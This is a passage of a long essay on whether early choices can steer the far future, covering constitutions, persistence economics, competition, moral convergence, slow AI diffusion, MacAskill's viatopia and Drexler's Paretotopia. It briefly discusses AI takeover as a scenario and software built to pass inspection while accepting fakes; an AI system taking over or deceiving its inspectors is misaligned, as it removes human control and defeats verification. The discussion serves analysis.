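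If every constitution faced the same constant risk of replacement, a median lifespan of 19 years would mean that 16% lasted 50 years, which is only slightly below the real figure. But only about one in 5,700 would last as long as the American constitution has, and countries have written far fewer than 5,700. Some constitutions are evidently much harder to replace than others. Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, are more detailed and had more groups involved in drafting them. A constitution that is easy to amend survives partly because later generations can change it, so its long life is weak evidence that its drafters controlled what came after them.

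However, a country can replace its constitution and keep much of what earlier governments created. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, but it still has the departments that the revolutionaries created in 1790.

Economists have looked for longer-lasting effects by comparing places with different histories. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell studied a forced labour system that Spain ran from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts just inside the system's boundary with similar districts just outside it. Nearly two centuries after abolition, households inside consumed about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher. Dell argues this is because Spain kept large landowners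 out of the districts that supplied the mines, while landowners elsewhere pressed the government for roads, which helped local farmers reach markets.

Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) gives a reason to be wary of such findings. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so 100 districts may contain only as much information as ten independent ones. A researcher who treats them as independent understates the margin of error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A result that seems to be six standard errors from zero is then only 1.9 away, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals, replacing the historical cause in each with random numbers that were similar for nearby places. In most of the studies, these random numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the actual historical cause did.

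Comparing neighbours, as Dell did, protects against some of these errors, but districts along a single boundary can still resemble each other. Kelly's results suggest that many studies couldn't have distinguished a lasting effect from chance, but they aren't evidence that early effects fade.

Even if Dell's estimate is right, it gives little reason to think people can steer the future. The Spanish officials wanted silver, and the effect on Peruvian households' consumption in 2001 was unintended. A sceptic can therefore accept that early choices have lasting effects but deny that anyone can predict those effects well enough to choose better.

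MacAskill compares society to a roulette ball, which eventually settles. This is a fair answer to people who expect society to keep changing just because it always has. But it doesn't answer sceptics who doubt that we can predict the long-run effects of our choices, because nobody at a roulette table can choose the slot. To answer them, MacAskill needs cases in which people can tell which way a choice will push the long-run future.

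A Forethought essay suggests the American founders as a possible example of people whose choices shape the distant future. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in modified form and become more influential. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on the same values, the founders will have moved the distant future in a direction they would have liked. But the example depends on the new technology working, because without it the American constitution will probably fail eventually, like other constitutions.

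Some people who accept the wash-out argument make an exception for human extinction and conclude that preventing it is the only reliable way to improve the distant future. MacAskill thinks extinction is less of an exception than it seems, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation. If none did, aliens might still settle this part of the universe. If each chance is one half, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as human civilisation on average, preventing extinction would then be worth only a quarter as much as it would be if nothing could replace humanity.

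AI takeover isn't an exception either, because the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who expects that civilisation to be worse than a human one is predicting how good the distant future will be, which the wash-out argument was supposed to rule out.

### Competition may choose for everyone

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so most people would probably have rejected the change if asked, but over thousands of years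 it reached nearly everyone.

Competition between digital minds could work much faster, because their owners could copy the most productive ones and edit the rest. Each edit might make a worker slightly more focused or more afraid of failing. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them do their jobs. Even if people or machines later stopped the competition, it might already have shaped their values.

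The modern world seems to offer many counterexamples, such as the many countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and using more of it would probably help their economies. Assadi suspects that this freedom to make uncompetitive choices is temporary. Most people now live far above subsistence, so societies can survive choices that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes so quickly that the most competitive way to organise a society at one stage has no time to displace the others before the next stage begins.

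MacAskill expects the end of major inventions to make rulers more secure, whereas Assadi thinks it might give competition enough time to determine the outcome. Who is right probably depends on whether the rulers still have rivals by then.

Assadi identifies three ways to prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted, or states could agree to avoid them. Alternatively, defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had the ships to reach them.

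Agreements can work without a government to enforce them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting positions and moved one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places and had a reason to watch for cheating. Rival states would find it harder to check on each other. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked legitimate to expert readers but would accept fakes. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Countries that wanted to enforce a treaty through shared AI would have to rule out such tricks in much more complicated systems.

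If competition is sure to decide whenever all three safeguards are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi deliberately gives no estimates. If each of these probabilities is one half, their product is 12.5%. For the product to fall below 1%, they would have to average about 21%. That means being nearly 80% confident in each safeguard, including the later ones in a world where the earlier ones had failed, which is a lot of confidence to have about politics in unprecedented conditions.

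A common objection to MacAskill is that actors who freeze their values will lose to those who can adapt. Suppose a group with frozen values holds 90% of the world's wealth and grows by 2% a year, while its rivals grow by 3%. Its share would fall to half in about 225 years and to a tenth in about 450. But during those first 225 years it could use its larger share to stop its rivals. A group can also keep the same aims while changing its methods. A government that wanted to preserve one religion forever could still copy its rivals' factories and weapons. It would fall behind only where its values forbade something useful, such as creating AI workers that suffer.

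Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D have a broader answer to the claim that competition must decide. They argue that over billions of years, physics gave rise to biological evolution, which gave rise to human culture. Each became the best explanation for much of what happened next. Nobody planned these changes, but people can at least try to plan the next one. If a sufficiently powerful person, group or coalition understood the long run, cared about it and could coordinate, it might notice new forces early and shape them before they became too strong. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D call the shift to this kind of deliberate steering the "choice transition". Once steering was dominant, it could last indefinitely, because those doing it could guard against whatever might replace it. A well-informed democracy could do the steering, so it wouldn't require a dictator.

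They think a choice transition is very likely at some point, but that AI might either hasten or delay it. Better forecasts and easier negotiations would help people steer. But companies can currently act on their owners' moral views and still make a profit, partly because their competitors are inefficient and also act on moral views. If competition from AI businesses removed that slack, a company that pursued anything besides growth might not survive.

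The idea of a choice transition shows that competition need not determine outcomes forever. This weakens Assadi's argument less than it might seem to, because he already allows for world government and strong agreements. He also points out that if decision-makers have little influence over history, they may be unable to stop competition. Still, his argument gives little reason to think the path is unimportant. Unlike early farmers, who had no way to coordinate across continents, governments today could try to build the safeguards he describes before competition becomes too intense.

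### Whether reflection leads to the same values

If people would eventually agree about what is good, it might not matter much who wins the competition or what they believe at the start. Many disagreements seem to be about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could lead them to agree. The argument therefore depends on how much disagreement would remain once such factual disputes were settled. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist between people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the relevant non-moral facts.

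Moorhouse and MacAskill set out the case for agreement in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) before arguing against it. Superintelligence could help people spot mistakes in their moral reasoning. Bostrom has compared the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and better minds might settle questions those philosophers could not. Great wealth could also make people more generous, because someone who already has every comfort gains little by spending another billion dollars on themselves. People who care about future generations may also save more than others, so people with such values would gradually control more of the world's wealth. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it.

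Moorhouse and MacAskill think people agree today partly because they haven't taken moral reflection very far. Almost everyone wants better health, since it helps with nearly any other goal. Once people are as healthy as they can be, someone who values pleasure might want to spend eternity in undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values getting what they want might regard that as a waste of a life. They compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in directions one degree apart, who are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres but nearly three kilometres apart after 100 miles.

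Past moral progress is also weak evidence that societies will converge on the same values. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of it. They converged with their neighbours because the government had more power. If Germany had won the Second World War, similar pressures might have made authoritarian values seem natural to most people today. Progress has also depended on victims who could strike, march and argue. Chickens can't, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not either, if their makers designed them never to complain.

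Forethought estimates that billionaires together have about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could spend $800 billion a year without becoming poorer, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. People may also want things for themselves that never lose their appeal, such as more copies of themselves or more galaxies than a rival.

The deeper objection is that people may fail to converge whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view may seem so strange or demanding that people who discover it prefer not to act on it. They might even avoid learning it, as someone might avoid a lecture on how much to give to charity. If there are no such truths, people have less reason to converge. Two people who both want to maximize happiness could still disagree about which experiences count as the happiest and which kinds of minds to build to produce them.

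The replies weaken this argument more than the sceptics' other three. Convergence requires people to reflect honestly, reach the same answers and act on them. It also requires that nobody prevents this by locking in their own values first, so the argument can't show that early decisions are harmless. MacAskill has nonetheless raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to 5% to 10%, partly because groups with different values might trade. For instance, people with fairly ordinary ideals could have the Milky Way while a smaller group of utilitarians took the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. But the utilitarians need something to trade with, which they won't have if somebody else has already taken all the power.

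Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would reach a nearly perfect future, which is a very high standard. People may agree much more on a lower one, such as long, healthy and prosperous lives for everyone. But the objection about power still applies, since a ruler can know what people need and refuse to provide it.

### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a short period in which everything is decided. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, predicts that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They treat the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, adoption by individuals, and the slow reorganisation of whole industries as separate stages. A laboratory breakthrough can speed up the first stage without doing much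 for the last. "Normal" puts AI in the same category as electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) emphasises that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

The history of earlier technologies supports this view. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power brought significant productivity gains only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. If such industries produce 2% of a country's output and their productivity rises by 7% a year, they add only 0.14 percentage points to national growth. In his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes how factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took 40 years to work out that electricity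 let them put machines wherever they were most useful, and to rearrange their factories and workforces accordingly.

The early use of AI showed signs of a similar delay. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. People use AI much more today. His talk has newer evidence about reliability. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, which a company could then safely hand over, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at every task. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that their capability rose dramatically while their reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

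Software is one of the fields where AI has spread fastest, but Narayanan says writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and people still spent as long on the rest, such as deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, engineers could produce only 50% more.

Narayanan says in the same talk that this way of thinking is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern. He and his colleagues are therefore testing whether AI can do open-ended research. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that human researchers have solved but not yet published, and those researchers judge the results. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reported in November that expert reviewers had clearly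 rejected the agents' papers. The list of essays *at a glance* calls this early evidence from two case studies. Two cases can't establish much about research in general, and newer models may do better, so the team plans to repeat the tests regularly.

The replies weaken Narayanan's argument the least. The roulette comparison and the case against moral convergence don't address it. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D warn that automated research could make a choice transition very fast, but Narayanan already allows for that. The historical evidence for his argument is good, and people can check his forecast against what companies do each year.

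Slow diffusion through the economy supports a narrower conclusion than the other arguments do, because some uses of AI could be decisive before most industries had adopted it. Nuclear weapons changed world politics within weeks of the first test, though only a handful of governments have ever owned any. A president who wanted to use AI to seize power would need it in the army and the ministries, but not in hospitals or law firms.

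Slow change can also be hard to reverse. The railways took decades to spread, and each new line made Stephenson's gauge harder to replace. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI could also spread slowly and still bring about a different kind of change from earlier technologies. People might have 30 years to decide how much authority to give AI in companies and governments, and still be unable to take it back at the end.

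Narayanan himself thinks a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. He expects preventing it to take hard political work. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform the institutions that slow AI down, for example by making drug testing faster. If they succeed, society will get the benefits sooner but have less time to notice its mistakes.

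## The view that we should aim for a good intermediate state

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill suggests aiming for a society that is well placed to work out where to go next. He doubts that anyone can describe the best society well enough to aim for it, but he also thinks that dealing with problems as they come up won't be enough. He compares this to being lost in the wilderness, where you may not know which way your destination lies but can still see that you should climb to higher ground.

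He defines the term more exactly in the notes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Suppose that outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of ending up worth nothing has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. Oddly, a society that is certain to reach 50 and stay there also qualifies, even though it isn't on track for a near-best future.

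If MacAskill's estimate of 5% to 10% for the future's expected value is on roughly the same scale, today's world would have to become five to ten times as promising to count as a viatopia.

### Popper's case against blueprints

One alternative to viatopia is utopianism, which means working out the ideal society and aiming for it. MacAskill objects that past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, mostly look dystopian now, and he expects ours to look as bad to our descendants. Popper had made a more detailed case against utopianism in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought politicians would do great harm if they followed the utopian's reasoning, which is that rational action needs an aim, so people should settle their ultimate aim before they act. He accepted that this reasoning is attractive.

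Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", in which politicians look for the greatest and most urgent evils and fight them by changing one institution at a time. His examples include unemployment insurance, arbitration courts and educational reform. A piecemeal engineer may have an ideal society in mind, but doesn't rebuild everything to match it.

Popper thought people could agree about evils much more easily than about ideals. Those who suffer can say so, and others can hardly claim they would want to change places with them. But almost nobody can judge whether a plan for a whole society would work or how much suffering it would cause. Since utopians have no rational way to settle disagreements about the final aim, he expected them to use force.

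He also thought utopians couldn't learn from their mistakes. Rebuilding a society disrupts many people's lives for years, so the rulers have to ignore a lot of complaints. Some of those complaints will be justified, and a government that suppresses them can't find out whether its measures are working. Powerful interests also come to depend on the plan, and people grow attached to it because they have sacrificed so much for it. If a single insurance scheme goes wrong, the damage is limited and the government can adjust the scheme.

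Engineers can design a whole factory on paper, and a utopian might cite this in defence of redesigning a whole society. Popper answered that engineers can do this only because they have learned from a long series of small improvements to earlier machines and factories, and that nobody has comparable experience of redesigning societies. He pointed out that even Lenin brought back money, markets and private property after his first attempt at complete reconstruction led to economic breakdown.

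The writer Kevin Kelly (2014), in *The Technium*, calls himself "a protopian, not a utopian". He believes in small improvements each year. He thinks new technologies create almost as many problems as they solve, but also give people new choices, which makes their overall effect slightly positive. Even a gain of 1% a year multiplies the starting level by 2.7 over a century. Kelly also criticizes prohibitions on technologies because they only postpone them, but postponement is often all that MacAskill wants.

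### When the problems arrive together

MacAskill thinks protopianism's piecemeal approach fails during the AI transition because people will face many huge problems at once and need some way to rank them. For example, governments will have to decide whether to speed AI up, to cure diseases and make everyone rich sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to cooperate. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin objects that if AI might soon kill everyone, that is an urgent problem too. MacAskill replies that such risks are harder to assess than death and poverty, which people can already see, and that protopianism gives no way to decide which matters more.

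This is a little unfair to Popper. He told politicians to fight the *greatest* evils, which does involve ranking them, and he warned against sweeping changes whose consequences nobody can calculate. That warning applies to a rapid AI build-up at least as well as to a revolution, so a follower of Popper could favour slowing down without any picture of the far future.

Popper's method works less well for harms that nobody has suffered yet. A law that gives star systems to whoever reaches them first hurts no one alive today, so no one will complain. Popper also assumed that mistakes are easy to correct, which is reasonable for unemployment insurance but not for an AI that enforces a constitution.

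### What a viatopia would contain

Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill proposes "societal primary goods", which would help a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His provisional list is:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
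- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk.

These five conditions aren't enough, because they are just as useful to a dictator. The society in which a small group seized the state and then shared the proceeds could meet them all. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that would let a society steer itself well. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win out over time. Its decisions should give people as much of what they value as possible, and its institutions should be hard to overturn.

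Wiblin suggests the idea may be vacuous, since it amounts to saying that people who want a good future should first get into a position where they are likely to reach one. MacAskill concedes that it is more a framework than a plan, but says it leads to different advice from utopianism or protopianism. Utopians might build an AI that pursues their favourite moral theory and put it in charge. Protopians might race towards AI that cures diseases. Someone aiming for viatopia would reject the first plan and might accept later cures in exchange for a lower risk of a permanently bad future.

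This view also leads MacAskill to favour spreading power widely. Some people who worry about extinction oppose this because they think one or a few powerful actors would be safer than many who could each build a bioweapon or a misaligned superintelligence. MacAskill replies that any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and, with no equals to argue with, would be less likely to improve them.

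### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for a viatopia is the long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. *Quotes about the long reflection* includes a passage from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre, that gives settling other star systems as an example of a decision that might have to wait.

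*'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Robin Hanson, 2021) collects estimates of how long the long reflection would take, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. MacAskill now thinks it unwise to require a long period, because superintelligence could do a great deal of thinking in a short time.

But more thinking might not be enough. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realise how bad they are. On this view, they need to correct their own flaws before they build very powerful AI, even if the AI would sincerely help them think.

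### Ways to keep options open

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests practical measures, though he expects many of his ideas to prove misguided or even harmful. One measure is to delay large-scale claims to resources in space. Governments could agree now on restrictions that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's economy.

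Another option is to put an expiry date on major new laws and institutions, so that they lapse unless legislators renew them. MacAskill thinks this would be especially useful for those governing AI rights and space resources, where nobody yet knows enough to decide well. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

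A 20-year term may be far too long in an intelligence explosion. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, 200 years' worth of technological change would happen before anyone had to renew a law. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of computation.

MacAskill would also like to slow the intelligence explosion. The United States and China might each gain by racing while the other held back. But each could promise to build only a certain number of power stations a year, and would soon notice if the other broke its promise, so cheating would bring only a short lead before the rival responded. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both countries would have reason to cooperate, since an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their positions. Limiting progress in software would be harder, because improvements to algorithms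 are much easier to hide than power stations.

### Hanson's static world

Hanson thinks a long reflection would require something close to tyranny. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his argument that many small choices, made by people with similar wants and expectations, add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson says that much control could fairly be called "world government". People would also get used to a static society and might come to see it as ideal. The reflection might never end if a small group could veto any proposal to stop it.

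The voting rule greatly affects whether the reflection ends. Suppose 20 governments each independently have a 90% chance of agreeing that it has gone on long enough. If the decision must be unanimous, they have only a 12% chance of ending it. If 14 votes are enough, the chance is over 99%.

One commenter replies that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it forbids those that are irreversible even in principle. Another answers that with unlimited resources almost everything except extinction could be reversed, so the rule would forbid almost nothing.

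Hanson argues convincingly against a reflection that holds most of society still for thousands of years. But he accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important decisions. MacAskill's proposals on space and temporary laws are of this kind. Slowing the whole intelligence explosion would affect much more of society, and would become more like the static world Hanson argues against the longer it lasted.

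### Decisions that can't wait for safety

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubts that people could eliminate the risks of extinction and vast suffering before making other consequential decisions. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes a similar objection, that making humanity safe would require the decisions people were supposed to postpone. For example, to stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence, governments might need powerful AI to inspect every large data centre in the world. They would have to decide whose orders the AI obeyed and what it did when governments disagreed, which might settle who held power for a long time.

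*Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* proposes that, if the world fails to cooperate, a small group with aligned AI should first end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to a process that allows for moral progress. It predicts that a group competent enough to do the first would probably be willing to do the second, and cites alignment researchers who are already trying to avoid imposing their own values.

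This relies heavily on the group's character. Once it had won, it would have more power than any government in history, and nobody could make it keep its promise. The researchers who hold these views today also may not be in charge by then.

A commenter on the essay thinks states could cooperate in time, since they have sometimes agreed on arms control fairly quickly. Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in August 1968, and countries signed one in 1972. But four years could be too long in an intelligence explosion. This objection to viatopia is therefore stronger than Hanson's. People will have to make some lasting decisions before they reach safety, and can at best choose the ones that keep the most options open.

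### A permanent rule against permanent rules

MacAskill's list calls for both open options and institutions that nobody can easily overturn, and these goals are in tension. Suppose a country decides that every law must expire after 20 years unless its legislature renews it. If this rule is also subject to expiry, a later government can let it lapse and then pass permanent laws. Exempting the rule would prevent this, but the country would then have one permanent law.

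A permanent rule against permanent rules is not a logical contradiction, because a country can consistently forbid every permanent rule except that one. The practical question is whether the exception does any harm. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill points to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, which he says partly locked in a method that avoids lock-in. The delegates made the procedures hard to change but left room for debate, experiment and amendment. Giving absolute power to one family would also have created a lasting system, but one with much less freedom to develop.

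Americans have amended their constitution 27 times, so it has left much open to change. But an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 13 of today's 50 can block one. The drafters also protected some of their bargains from amendment. No amendment could ban the import of slaves before 1808, and none can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Americans abolished slavery by amendment only after a civil war. A terrible wrong can therefore last a long time under an open procedure, especially if those who suffer from it can't vote.

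Keeping everything open also has risks. One commenter on *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* worries that preserving the future's freedom also leaves torture possible. If a ban on torturing digital minds came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 99% chance of passing each time, it would have a 61% chance of surviving 50 renewals, or a thousand years. Most people would presumably want to make that ban permanent. But they would then have to decide what else should be permanent, and viatopia was meant to leave those moral questions for later.

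### Whether viatopia supplies a route

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that the proposal is itself utopian, because people who can't agree on anything important won't agree on this either. The objection has some force. A viatopia would include the ability to avoid destructive competition, but the United States and China would already need much of that ability to agree on the delays that are supposed to lead there.

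Aiming for viatopia therefore still leaves us without a route, now to the intermediate state rather than the final one. It also leaves less time to find one, because a viatopia has to exist before anyone makes the decisions it is meant to protect, whereas people can wait for an ideal society as long as it remains reachable.

Aiming for an intermediate state is still worthwhile, because a nearer target is easier to agree on and to work towards. A socialist and a libertarian who want very different societies could both vote for a time limit on property rights in space. Popper's warning that people can't tell whether a step leads towards a distant ideal also applies less when the goal is only a few years away. And some of the steps don't need international agreement. A legislature could put an expiry date in its next AI law whatever other countries did, whereas a limit on power stations would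 work only if rival countries accepted it too.

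## The view that a shared picture of abundance can change the route

Rival countries might accept limits more readily if they could see how much they would gain by staying at peace. The engineer Eric Drexler argued this in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. On his view, a picture of the end state can change the route if enough people believe it, because rivals who expect enormous wealth have less reason to fight over how to divide it.

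Economists call an outcome Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopia" is a range of futures in which nearly everyone gains so much that almost all of today's competitors would strongly prefer them to the present. "Paretotopian goal alignment" is his name for the way this prospect could bring their aims together.

### A thousandfold gain

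Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources, and AI is about to multiply the total. If they cooperate, each gets half of the larger total. Either could instead try to grab 90% of it. A country that tries this and fails keeps only what it has now.

In the 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler values resources on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

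Let *G* be the factor by which the total grows and *p* the chance that a grab fails. Measured from each country's present position, cooperation is worth ln *G* and a failed grab is worth nothing. A successful grab is worth ln(1.8*G*), because 90% of the total is 1.8 times as much as half of it. A grab therefore pays if

(1 − *p*) × ln(1.8*G*) > ln *G*

which means that *p* must be less than ln 1.8 ÷ ln(1.8*G*).

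| Growth of the total | Value of cooperating | Extra value of a successful grab | A grab pays if its chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 0.59 | 20% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 0.59 | 8% |

With 1.5-fold growth, the grabber risks 0.41 to gain 0.59, which is a good bet at even odds. With 1,000-fold growth, it risks 6.91 to gain the same 0.59, so the bet is worth taking only if the chance of success is above about 92%. Few governments could be that sure of taking most of the world's resources from a rival with nuclear weapons.

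Governments have never had to plan for growth like this. Drexler gives 3.5% a year as the typical growth rate for the world economy. At that rate, output takes about 12 years to grow 1.5-fold and about 200 years to grow 1,000-fold.

### What the result depends on

The result would be much weaker without diminishing returns. If twice as many resources were always worth twice as much, a grab would be worthwhile at any chance of failure below 71% with 1.5-fold growth, and below 44% with 1,000-fold growth. Growth beyond that would hardly lower the threshold.

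The penalty for failure matters even more. If a country that tried to grab 90% and failed still received a tenth of the enlarged total, growth would add the same amount to the logarithmic value of cooperation, victory and defeat, so it wouldn't affect the choice between them. A grab would have a higher expected value than cooperation if its chance of failure was below 27%, whether the total grew 1.5-fold or 1,000-fold. The case for peace therefore depends mainly on assuming that a country which fights and loses will miss the abundance altogether. That might be true after a long war that destroyed factories and data centres, but not after a quick defeat by a generous victor.

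Drexler doesn't take the logarithm literally. He points out that someone with $100,000 a year to spend would probably care far more about getting $200,000 than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. If so, the extra value of a successful grab shrinks as the total grows, which helps his argument. But some people's aims weaken it. A group that wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people may value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first.

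MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument that doesn't require diminishing returns. If cooperation helps the world reach abundance safely, a smaller share of the total could be worth more to a country than what it should expect from competing. For example, 40% of 1,000 is 400, while an even chance of winning everything is worth only 250 if sabotage has held the total down to 500.

Drexler adds in a footnote that decision-makers must face effectively a single choice about the whole expansion. This condition is hard to meet. Seventeen rounds of 1.5-fold growth multiply the total almost 1,000-fold, but a government that looks only one round ahead faces the 59% threshold every time. Politicians who expect to leave office in four years may have little reason to look further.

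For this reason, Drexler wants people to prepare the picture before the growth begins. Officials don't yet take seriously the technologies he considers realistic, so he would start with milder versions, such as very cheap solar power instead of energy on the scale of the Solar System. Experts from rival countries could draft agreements in unofficial talks. Governments would have a tested alternative to their old policies when events gave them what he calls a "hard shove", and each would know the others had seen it.

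### Rank, power and a last scramble

Growth can't provide more positional goods, but Drexler suggests that abundance could end poverty without changing anyone's rank, with billionaires building starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their place, but not a government that wants to overtake its rival. If a country values only its share of the total, the threshold with 1,000-fold growth is 44% again, because dividing every outcome by the same total doesn't change the odds at which a grab is worthwhile.

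Drexler concedes that concern for status can limit the alignment of goals, and that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". He also assumes that countries can be secure even if their rivals have far more resources. He thinks advanced AI would make this possible through strong defences, but in the 2024 essay he leaves the detailed argument for elsewhere. Without such defences, a country with a tenth of the enlarged total would be 200 times as rich as it is now but might still be unable to stop its neighbour from taking everything.

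Abundance could also encourage bullying. Suppose one country announces that it is taking 90%. On the logarithmic scale, the other country gets 5.30 by accepting the remaining tenth. If it resists, it gets 6.91 if the bully backs down and nothing if war destroys the gains, so resisting is better only if the chance of war is below about 23%. The bully does better by making the demand if its chance of failure is under 8%, and it might think the chance is that low if it expects its rival to give in. The thousandfold gain makes war less attractive to both countries, but it may reward the first to commit to an unfair division.

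The most dangerous period may come before AI makes anyone rich. Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* argues that if a country or group expects a rival to become able to take over the world soon, it has an interest in destroying that rival first. This would be true even if AGI were impossible, as long as the country or group believed otherwise. AI that could multiply a country's production a thousandfold could presumably also multiply its drones and missiles. A government that believed Drexler's picture of abundance might therefore conclude that it had only a few years to avoid permanent inferiority, and join a final race for advantage.

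### Promises to share

Cooperation is worth 6.91 only if the other country keeps its promise to share. Suppose a government thinks its rival will share with probability *c*, and will otherwise leave it with what it has today. With 1,000-fold growth, a grab pays if (1 − *p*) × 7.50 is greater than *c* × 6.91. If the government trusts the promise completely, a grab pays only when *p* is below 8%. That threshold rises to 17% if it thinks the promise is 90% reliable, and to 54% if it thinks the promise is 50% reliable. A 1,000-fold gain that the rival has an even chance of sharing therefore deters a grab about as weakly as a 1.5-fold gain that the rival is certain to share.

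People inside a country can have the same doubts about their own government. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries about how they would like to share wealth from AI. If AI automated many jobs, 57% would most like free public services for their community, and only 10% would choose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% chose direct cash payments to people. The organisation suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. 56% of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right, and corruption was the most common worry about a fund.

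The Collective Intelligence Project recruited its respondents online, and two-thirds of them were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. Still, their answers suggest that people's finances affect whether they expect to share in the abundance. Among financially comfortable respondents, 59% thought AI's benefits would reach them personally, compared with 40% of those who were struggling.

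Even if everyone keeps their promises, the first division could matter for a long time. A country that accepts a tenth of the enlarged total may be getting an excellent deal for its living citizens. But if its economy then grows at the same rate as its rival's, the rival's descendants will still have nine times as many AI workers as its own, and perhaps nine times as many votes on any council that allocates resources in space.

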